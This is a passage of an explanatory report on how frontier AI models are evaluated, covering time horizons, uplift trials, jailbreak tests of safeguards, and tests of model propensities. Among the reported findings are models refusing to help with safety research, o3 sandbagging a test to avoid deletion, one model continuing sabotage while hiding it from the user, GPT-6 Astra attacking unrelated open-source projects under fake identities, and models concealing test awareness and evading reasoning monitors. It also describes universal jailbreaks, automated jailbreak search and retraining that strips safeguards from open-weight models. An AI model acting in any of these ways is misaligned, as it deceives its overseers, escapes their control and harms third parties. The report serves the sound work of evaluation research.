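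UK AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, would finish the whole attack 19% of the time. With a 98% chance per step it would finish 52% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 72%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can often retry them, but they show how completed attacks can go from rare to common after a small improvement in the underlying skill. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks, although one hard step in the middle can stop a model from reaching later steps it could have completed.

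If a model completes a cyber range, that is strong evidence that it can carry out that attack on that simulated network without human help. It is much weaker evidence about how many real networks the model could break into, because nobody knows how typical the simulated one is.

The same problem affects software tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences METR itself identified between its original tasks and real work. In the tasks, the environment usually stayed the same unless the agent changed it, few tasks penalized a single mistake, and none involved other agents. Those conditions may be fairly realistic for someone fixing a bug in an isolated program, but not for a hacker on a monitored network.

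### The time horizon

A list of passed and failed tasks is difficult to use in a policy discussion. METR summarises such a list with a model's time horizon, which requires knowing how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. These professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the result would be the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

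METR then tests the model on all the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's chance of success, the curve can be written as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *β* determines how steeply success falls, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside exp is zero, so *p* is one half.

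Suppose the fitted curve gives a model an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and a 20% chance on 16-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 4). Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, over which the odds fall by a factor of 16, so each doubling halves them. The odds are even after two doublings, which puts the 50% horizon at four hours.

The same model's 80% horizon is only one hour, and the curve reaches 99% at about two and a half minutes. An official deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised would care more about those figures than about the four-hour figure. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

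A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in four hours. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the code, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

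Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days, which would multiply them by about ten in a year. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. In January, METR had estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, but the two estimates rest on different tasks and models, so the difference does not establish that progress slowed.

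### How solid the horizons are

Witkin's main objection is to the human completion times. The original study used 286 successful attempts, about three for each task that took between a few seconds and a working day. METR found the people who made them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also offered bonuses for speed. When METR tried tasks from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A model with a five-hour horizon might therefore have a horizon of an hour or less when measured against experienced employees.

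Other errors make the horizons too short. METR leaves out people who failed a task, many of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported ten hours could mean anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

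The doubling time changes much less, by under 10% in every version of that analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor too, and the factor cancels out when we compare one model with another.

Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Specialists may save a lot of time on long tasks and very little on short ones. If each doubling on METR's scale equaled only 0.8 of a doubling for a specialist, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.5 months. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, that could also create a bias in the opposite direction, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

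The trend in METR's graph is good evidence of rapid improvement on self-contained software tasks, though Witkin is right that the number of hours should not be taken literally. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph supports no meaningful conclusions at all. For slow contractors to explain all of a rise from one hour to 27, they would have to be 27 times slower than specialists on the longest tasks and no slower on one-hour tasks, and Witkin presents no evidence of such a gap.

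Equal multiples on the scale do not always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the assumption was close to correct.

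### Why measurement is getting harder

METR has struggled to keep its task set hard enough to measure the latest models. Even after METR enlarged the set in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on this set were unreliable. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the range of the set, so METR has to estimate it by extending the fitted curve past the data.

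Small decisions about how to fit the curve then have large effects. METR (2026) describes a mistake it made with regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values. Correcting it lowered METR's estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimates for older models changed less because more of the tasks were near the limit of those models' ability.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. If horizons grow tenfold in another year, METR will need tasks of around 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. At $100 an hour, the top of the basic pay range that Witkin reports, having three people attempt one such task would cost $81,000. The models might also be obsolete by the time those people finished.

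Human times also become less useful as a measure of difficulty when people are no longer clearly better at the work. According to Kinniment and colleagues, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but measuring that improvement requires expert judgement, which is slower than running a program and harder to standardise. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one such task, scoring philosophical arguments.

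### Trials with people

In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a task with AI and another attempts the same task without it. If the organisers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ only by chance in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

The strongest such trial in biology is the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant difference between novices with and without AI. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and those judging the samples did not know which participants had used AI. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers, so participants using AI could get more from them than an ordinary customer could.

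The trial's main weakness was that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With actual rates near 6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

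Hong and colleagues combined results from all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a very large average effect from mid-2025 models, though it would be stronger if they had planned the analysis before seeing the results. AI also appeared to speed up some of the work, as participants who had it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

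The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, either of which would have made the work harder. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, start with more experience or use a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests how many people went wrong before their laboratory skills could matter. In the DNA-assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have given everyone a 41% chance of success.

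Trials on a computer are easier to run and tend to find larger effects. The study by Zhang and colleagues found a roughly fourfold improvement. AI raised novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, but most of their answers were still wrong. Reporting both percentages shows how much the AI helped without exaggerating the novices' ability, as the multiple alone would.

Researchers can also compare one AI model with another, so they don't need to find participants willing to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the newer model's advantage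 over the older one on a single task, but not how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

### How well scores predict real work

The biology evidence suggests that test scores predict the direction of change better than its size. Newer models score higher and give better laboratory advice, but the scores did not predict how few novices would succeed in the laboratory.

Software has a similar gap. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be badly documented or difficult for the next engineer to change. Witkin points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at the messier half of the tasks that took people at least a minute. Current models would surely do better, but the result shows that an average over tidy tasks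 can hide much weaker performance on messy ones.

The pace of progress may also differ between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's time horizons. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models on enormous numbers of problems. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little data from older models to be confident that there was none. A minister who used the time-horizon trend to predict progress in legal work, for example, would be assuming that AI improves at the same pace there as in work that is much easier to check.

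One way around the problem is to measure what happens in the workplace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes doing this for AI research, because existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Its proposed measures include how researchers divide their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many AI errors escape human review. Companies hold most of this information. The paper suggests that outsiders working from public sources start with the number of researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders with closer access may still be unable to publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

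## Measuring how well safeguards hold

One successful attack is enough for outside evaluators to refute a company's claim that its safeguards are secure, but they can never fully confirm the claim. Even a hundred failed attacks show only that a particular team found no weakness with the time, money and access it had. The 3/*n* rule is little help, because attackers change their approach after each failure.

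Evaluators can still support a narrower claim, for example, that experts with ordinary customer access spent 100 hours on a system and got no useful help with a specific kind of attack. This is useful because most people who might misuse the system have less skill and patience than the experts.

Testers spend most of their effort trying to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across many forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that these matter more than narrow ones because serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needed a new bypass for each exchange would have to put in steeply increasing effort and would get worse work out of the model. OpenAI thinks that someone trying to make a biological weapon would also need repeated help, though it calls this a hypothesis. If a single answer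 could supply the missing step, a narrow bypass would be enough.

### What a report on safeguards should contain

A finding that safeguards held means little unless the reader knows who attacked them. OpenAI wants safeguard tests to match a particular kind of attacker. A test with a small budget may support only a claim about resistance to simple prompting, while one with a very large budget can exaggerate the danger from attackers who have far less to spend. The international network of government evaluators also warns that safeguards may work differently in different languages and cultures, so a test in English is weak evidence about a chatbot's behaviour in Swahili.

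A report should also say how much harmful material the attackers obtained and how good it was, because a bypass can make a model's answers worse. OpenAI measured this on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks, for the best universal jailbreak that its automated search found against GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, it solved 10.0% under the jailbreak. Blocking caused that fall, since the jailbreak alone barely reduced the model's performance. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks under the jailbreak, but this result covers only one known attack, which OpenAI had just worked to stop.

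### Expert time as a measure of strength

Evaluators nearly always get past safeguards eventually, so they often report how long it took. UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden answers that were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

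The time needed to break a system's safeguards rose sharply in at least one case. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

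The fortyfold figure is good evidence that the second developer had made an expert's job harder, but it does not describe the whole industry. AISI chose one of the most heavily defended subjects, and it found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems. Within a single system, forbidden answers were often much easier to get on subjects other than biology. Part of the increase is also because somebody had already published an attack that worked on the first system. AISI measured how often the models complied, which does not establish that a novice could have used the answers.

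In data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Differences in scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The work a developer puts into its defences seems to matter much more, so evaluators have to test each system's safeguards separately.

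Hours of expert time are also becoming harder to interpret as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years. Reporting only the hours people worked would leave out most of that effort.

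Not every attacker has to find a jailbreak from scratch. If someone spends seven hours finding one and posts it online, the next user may need only minutes. How quickly a developer notices and blocks a new attack may therefore matter as much as how long the attack took to find, and a test before release does not measure the developer's response time.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 shows why reports need to cover what happened after an attack succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps, and it took six hours of expert work to develop.

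OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received was misconfigured. The test therefore showed that experts could break an earlier configuration in six hours, but not whether they could break the one OpenAI released. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from its other external testing campaigns. This is evidence that OpenAI had fixed those particular weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop attacks nobody had tried.

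OpenAI's choice of queries doesn't weaken the finding, because success on a company's own list is enough to prove a weakness. If the attack had failed, though, AISI would have had no evidence about requests that OpenAI had left out.

Three months later, OpenAI said its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Both can be true, because a filter can stop far more of what unskilled attackers send and still fail against experts.

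Unlike criminals, the AISI experts could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of the policy and learn immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. An outsider may therefore need much longer than the "hours" the experts took. That time is comparable with the six hours for GPT-5.5 only if the testers had the same help then. If AISI had failed despite these advantages, that would have been unusually strong evidence that the safeguards were hard to beat.

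Four private organisations also spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. An official who read only that OpenAI had fixed everything the private testers found would get too favourable a picture of the safeguards.

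### What NIST's theorem proves

In June 2026 NIST said that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof appears in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). The formal result is narrower than NIST's description.

Vassilev's theorem is about checkers that accept a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. According to the theorem, every such checker can never verify at least one true statement about the prompts a policy forbids. One version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Another allows only prompts that fit in a model's context window and assumes far fewer guardrails than possible prompts.

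The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the compression of prompts. It uses the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer can print the prompt *x*". If prompts can be of any length, this must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of that size. If the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts, a program could search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and then print it. The program would need some fixed instructions plus about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*. If the instructions took 10,000 bits and *n* were a million, the program would be about 10,020 bits long, yet it would print a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify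 the statement for any prompt.

The checker therefore cannot verify that a prompt is hard to compress. But a filter can block the prompt without verifying this, and the proof takes *x* from the prompts that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof has no step that leads from compression to evasion. A filter that blocks every prompt is a finite guardrail that nothing can evade. Such a filter would be useless, so a theorem ruling out perfect guardrails would have to require that the system still answer legitimate requests, which Vassilev's theorem does not.

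NIST's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. It recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails to stop them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. UK AISI's record of breaking every system it tested supports this advice better than the proof does.

Even if NIST's broader reading were right, it would not show that safeguards are futile. The theorem applies equally whether a bypass takes ten minutes or ten years to find. It also gives attackers no method for finding one, as Vassilev points out, and does not show whether the answers they got would be useful to them. An official deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to release still needs tests of that system.

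### When a result expires

A safeguard result applies to one configuration at one time, so AISI's result for GPT-5.5 was already out of date when customers received the product.

New models can change the results just as much. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. These figures measure the models' own refusals on OpenAI's tests, so we can't use them to estimate how long UK AISI would need to break the whole system around Astra.

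Updates can also weaken a safeguard. On OpenAI's tests with severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It also wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3%. Many researchers would welcome that trade-off, but a government relying on the GPT-5.5 results would not know about it.

A test result can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, because outsiders may discover new ways around the safeguards. In 2024 UK AISI suggested retesting when this happens, as well as after model updates, new tools, longer context windows or new options for customers to train the model further.

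Developers can easily rerun old attacks to check that earlier fixes still work. OpenAI did this for Astra and added new rounds of automated attacks. Rerunning an old attack will catch a hole that has reopened, but it may miss a slightly different attack on the same weakness. It is therefore better to have the original outside team return and try variations. UK AISI could do this with GPT-5.6 because it worked with OpenAI over several rounds.

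### Models whose safeguards users can remove

Tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 assume that OpenAI controls the safeguards, but users control them when a model is open-weight. Users can train the model to stop refusing or, as AISI points out, disable any separate monitoring model. The developer cannot patch copies people have already downloaded. CAISI's refusal counts for GLM-5.2 therefore apply only to users who leave the safeguards in place.

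In a more informative test, the evaluator sets a budget for data, computing power and expertise, retrains the model within that budget to remove its safeguards, and then measures what the model can do. If the refusals disappear after an hour of cheap training, the evaluator should treat the model as if it never refused and report its full capabilities.

Developers can try to make safeguards harder to remove by keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026 AISI reported on this approach in open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trained the model further. Evaluators could measure durability by how much retraining it takes to restore the missing ability, much as they can measure a closed system's safeguards by how many hours experts need to break them. If an evaluator failed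 to restore the ability, that would not show that others would fail too.

Open-weight models also limit what strong safeguards on closed models can achieve. AISI argues that these safeguards give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. In July 2026 it found that leading open-weight models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even a perfect safeguard on the best closed model would give defenders only a few months before attackers could get similar help from a model with no working safeguards.

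## Measuring how a model tends to behave when it may notice the test

Safeguards protect against people who misuse a model, but a model can also misbehave when nobody has asked it to. Whether it will is a question of propensity. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what a model can do. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a claim about propensity covers situations the evaluator has never seen. Before release, most of the evidence comes from situations the evaluator has staged.

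Suppose a ministry wants to know whether an AI agent would ever secretly alter the records it manages. An evaluator builds an imitation ministry, gives the agent a reason to alter the records, and runs the test 300 times. If the agent never does it, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of tampering in the imitation. That bound applies to the real ministry only if the agent behaves the same way in both. It might not, because the real ministry will have problems the evaluator didn't think of, or because the agent notices that the imitation is fake.

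Misbehaviour in a staged test is hard to interpret too. Evaluators design these scenarios to provoke it, so a 10% failure rate does not mean that the model will misbehave in one in ten ordinary sessions.

### Testing for research sabotage

AI companies increasingly use models to help build later models. A model whose aims conflicted with that work could quietly do it badly, for example by putting a subtle bug into a monitoring tool. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for this behaviour.

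In each test, the model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. A second model played the user and invented the output of every tool the tested model called. The tests ran on Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic that lets the second model rewind a conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or says it may be in a test. Petri's invented tools and users were often implausible, so the researchers replaced the tools with reconstructions of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

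The researchers varied the aim of the research, such as reducing models' self-preservation or improving their mathematics. They also varied the method, whether the model worked alone or with a user, and whether the research would change the tested model or a different one. These variations act as controls. If a model sabotaged work on self-preservation but not on mathematics, the aim would be the likely cause. If it sabotaged research only when the results would change the model itself, that would look like self-protection.

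Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The grader may also have missed some sabotage, since it was hard to tune without real cases.

The researchers did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Their stated reasons included that self-preservation is sometimes valid and that a model should not take part in its own training without human approval. The refusal rate depended heavily on the aim of the research, but a threat to the model itself made no overall difference. An open refusal is less dangerous than hidden sabotage because the user can see it, but a refused task provides no evidence about whether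 the model would have sabotaged it.

The refusals also occurred outside the tests. When one of the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format the study's scenario descriptions, it declined, saying it did not want to assist with research involving deception.

Souly and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it would not be caught, or in response to a trigger they did not try. They also tested only one route to harm, in a limited set of scenarios.

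### How recognisable the scenarios were

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Souly and colleagues first measured it by counting how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. An early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. A model that mentions a test may not believe it is in one, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence that it didn't notice one, because the researchers could not see its reasoning.

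They also checked whether models could tell a test from real use. They took logs of real work that AISI staff had done with Claude Code, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulated company. The simulation was fairly convincing. When asked to pick it out, the best model was right 62% of the time, and most of the others scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

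Models could reliably distinguish the sabotage scenarios from the staff's ordinary sessions, often by noting that the work was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness driven by an unrealistic environment. They point out that it may do no harm if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. But this holds only as long as the suspicion persists. If a company routinely gave a model sensitive research, the model might stop suspecting a test, and its behaviour in the original scenarios would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

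### Later tests with mixed results

UK AISI repeated the sabotage test on GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July 2026. OpenAI reports that AISI again confirmed no sabotage and that this model never refused to help. AISI also placed the model partway through runs in which sabotage had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of these runs, and in 76% of those cases it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but not in its messages to the user.

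In September, AISI ran the sabotage test on GPT-6 Astra and again found no sabotage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI also ran a new test, which gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects unrelated to the challenge. It created fake identities and contributed useful code to win the developers' trust before trying to slip in malicious code.

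Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%). An official who had seen only the sabotage results would have had a much more favourable impression of the model. The two sets of results are consistent because the tests put the model in different situations, but good behaviour in one was a poor guide to behaviour in the other.

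Evaluation awareness makes even the 12% hard to interpret. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it knew were fake, the figure overstates the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds. A model that mistakes reality for a test could do real damage. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

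### Reading the model's reasoning

Most evidence that models notice tests comes from reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Evaluators can search these traces for remarks about tests or graders. Searching takes little effort and is often informative, but it misses anything the model doesn't write down.

The rates also depend on the tests and settings. Apollo Research, the non-profit that tests for deception, found test awareness in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples, according to OpenAI's April 2026 report. The figure for a version of the same model was 43% in OpenAI's July report and 27.7% in its September report. Readers can reasonably compare models within one report, but a trend across the three would be meaningless.

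Even within one report, a lower rate of spoken awareness may not mean that a model notices tests less often. Apollo found spoken awareness in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5, but warned that the newer model might just be showing its awareness less. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that give some support to that concern. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

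Models can also recognise a test but misunderstand its purpose. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test was for. So an evaluator who finds that a model recognised a test can't assume that this made it behave better.

### Editing the reasoning

To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, evaluators can alter the reasoning and see what happens. Apollo and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3. They counted covert actions, in which a model misrepresents, omits or conceals information that its users or developers would consider important. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives the results:

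| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert thoughts about being in a test | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing the thoughts nearly doubled the rate, and inserting them cut it by about a quarter. This is much better evidence than a count of remarks, because the researchers caused the change themselves. The result suggests that ordinary test results made o3 look more honest than it would have been in use.

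Even the 24.2% may be too low, since the model may still recognise a test after the sentence mentioning it is deleted from its reasoning. The edited reasoning may also seem odd to the model and affect its behaviour for other reasons. o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of cases after the researchers inserted thoughts about being tested, so awareness alone did not prevent covert action.

Test awareness could mislead someone comparing two models. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and 5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of the evaluator's tests, it will act covertly in 12.5% of them. A successor with the same tendencies that recognises 90% of the tests will act covertly in 6.5%. The evaluator would measure a drop of almost half, even though the successor is no safer.

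### Probing and steering

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can look for awareness of being tested that the model never puts into words. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. If both figures are shares of the same runs, reading the model's reasoning alone would have caught about one in nine cases of awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models. It also described awareness in Mythos 5 that month as significant and not always spoken.

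The usual tool is a linear probe. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They gave it pairs of short texts that differed only in whether the answer to a question such as "are you in a test?" was yes or no. They then averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

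***v*** = mean(activations for "test") − mean(activations for "not a test")

The result, scaled to a standard length, is a direction ***v*** that should point towards "test". To score a new prompt, the researchers took the dot product of ***v*** with the activations at each token, averaged over all the tokens and checked whether the average passed a threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues' chosen probe gave a randomly picked test prompt a higher score than a randomly picked real-use prompt about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers that used only the length of the prompt or its special characters reached 58% and 60%, so the probe detected more than those superficial features. Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers use to test for deception. It classified 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts in the four sets as test-like.

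These figures are worrying for anyone who relies on such tests, but they do not show that the model knew it was in a test. The probe also responded to mathematics questions from real users, presumably because they looked like exam questions. A pattern in the activations may also have no effect on what the model does.

Steering is a way to check whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for six open-weight models. While a model is running, the researcher adds *αc* to its activations, where *c* is a vector in the direction of test awareness and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, and a negative *α* pushes it away from doing so.

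Anthropic used a similar technique to suppress awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. This suggests the unsteered results were somewhat too favourable. But steering a model's activations can also disturb it in unrelated ways, so evaluators need to compare the effect with that of equally strong steering in a random direction.

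Apollo argues that developers will find it harder to train signs of test awareness out of a model's activations than out of its text. This is plausible, but a probe detects only the pattern its builders looked for, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a single direction captures all of a model's test awareness. Outsiders can probe open-weight models freely, but they depend on the developer for access to the activations of the leading closed models. Apollo wants developers to give outside evaluators the same access as their own staff.

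### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly on it and so look less dangerous than it is. O'Brien describes a case from Apollo's work with OpenAI in which o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but then submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

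Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a similar way in 2026, by letting the model find out that a high score might lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered with 100% accuracy on two versions of one test and 99.6% on a second test. OpenAI takes this as a sign that there was little strategic underperformance. But on that second test, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model was aware of being tested in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to underperform, compared with 0% of otherwise similar samples without that incentive. In some of its reasoning, the model called the exercise a sandbagging test.

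The incentive itself seems to have revealed the test. To test for sandbagging, evaluators need to give the model an incentive to underperform, but that incentive may let the model detect the test.

The other 48% of samples, which showed no clear signs of awareness, are more reassuring than the headline suggests. The model got only 0.4% of all answers wrong, so even if every error fell in these samples, it still answered about 99% of them correctly. However, the model may have been aware of the test in some of these samples without Apollo being able to see it in the reasoning.

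That doubt has since grown. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and hide it, the model could escape detection by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They are evidence that Astra can sandbag unnoticed, but do not suggest that it tends to. They also mean that a reasoning trace with no sign of sandbagging is now weak evidence that the model is not sandbagging.

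### When Apollo declined to give a verdict

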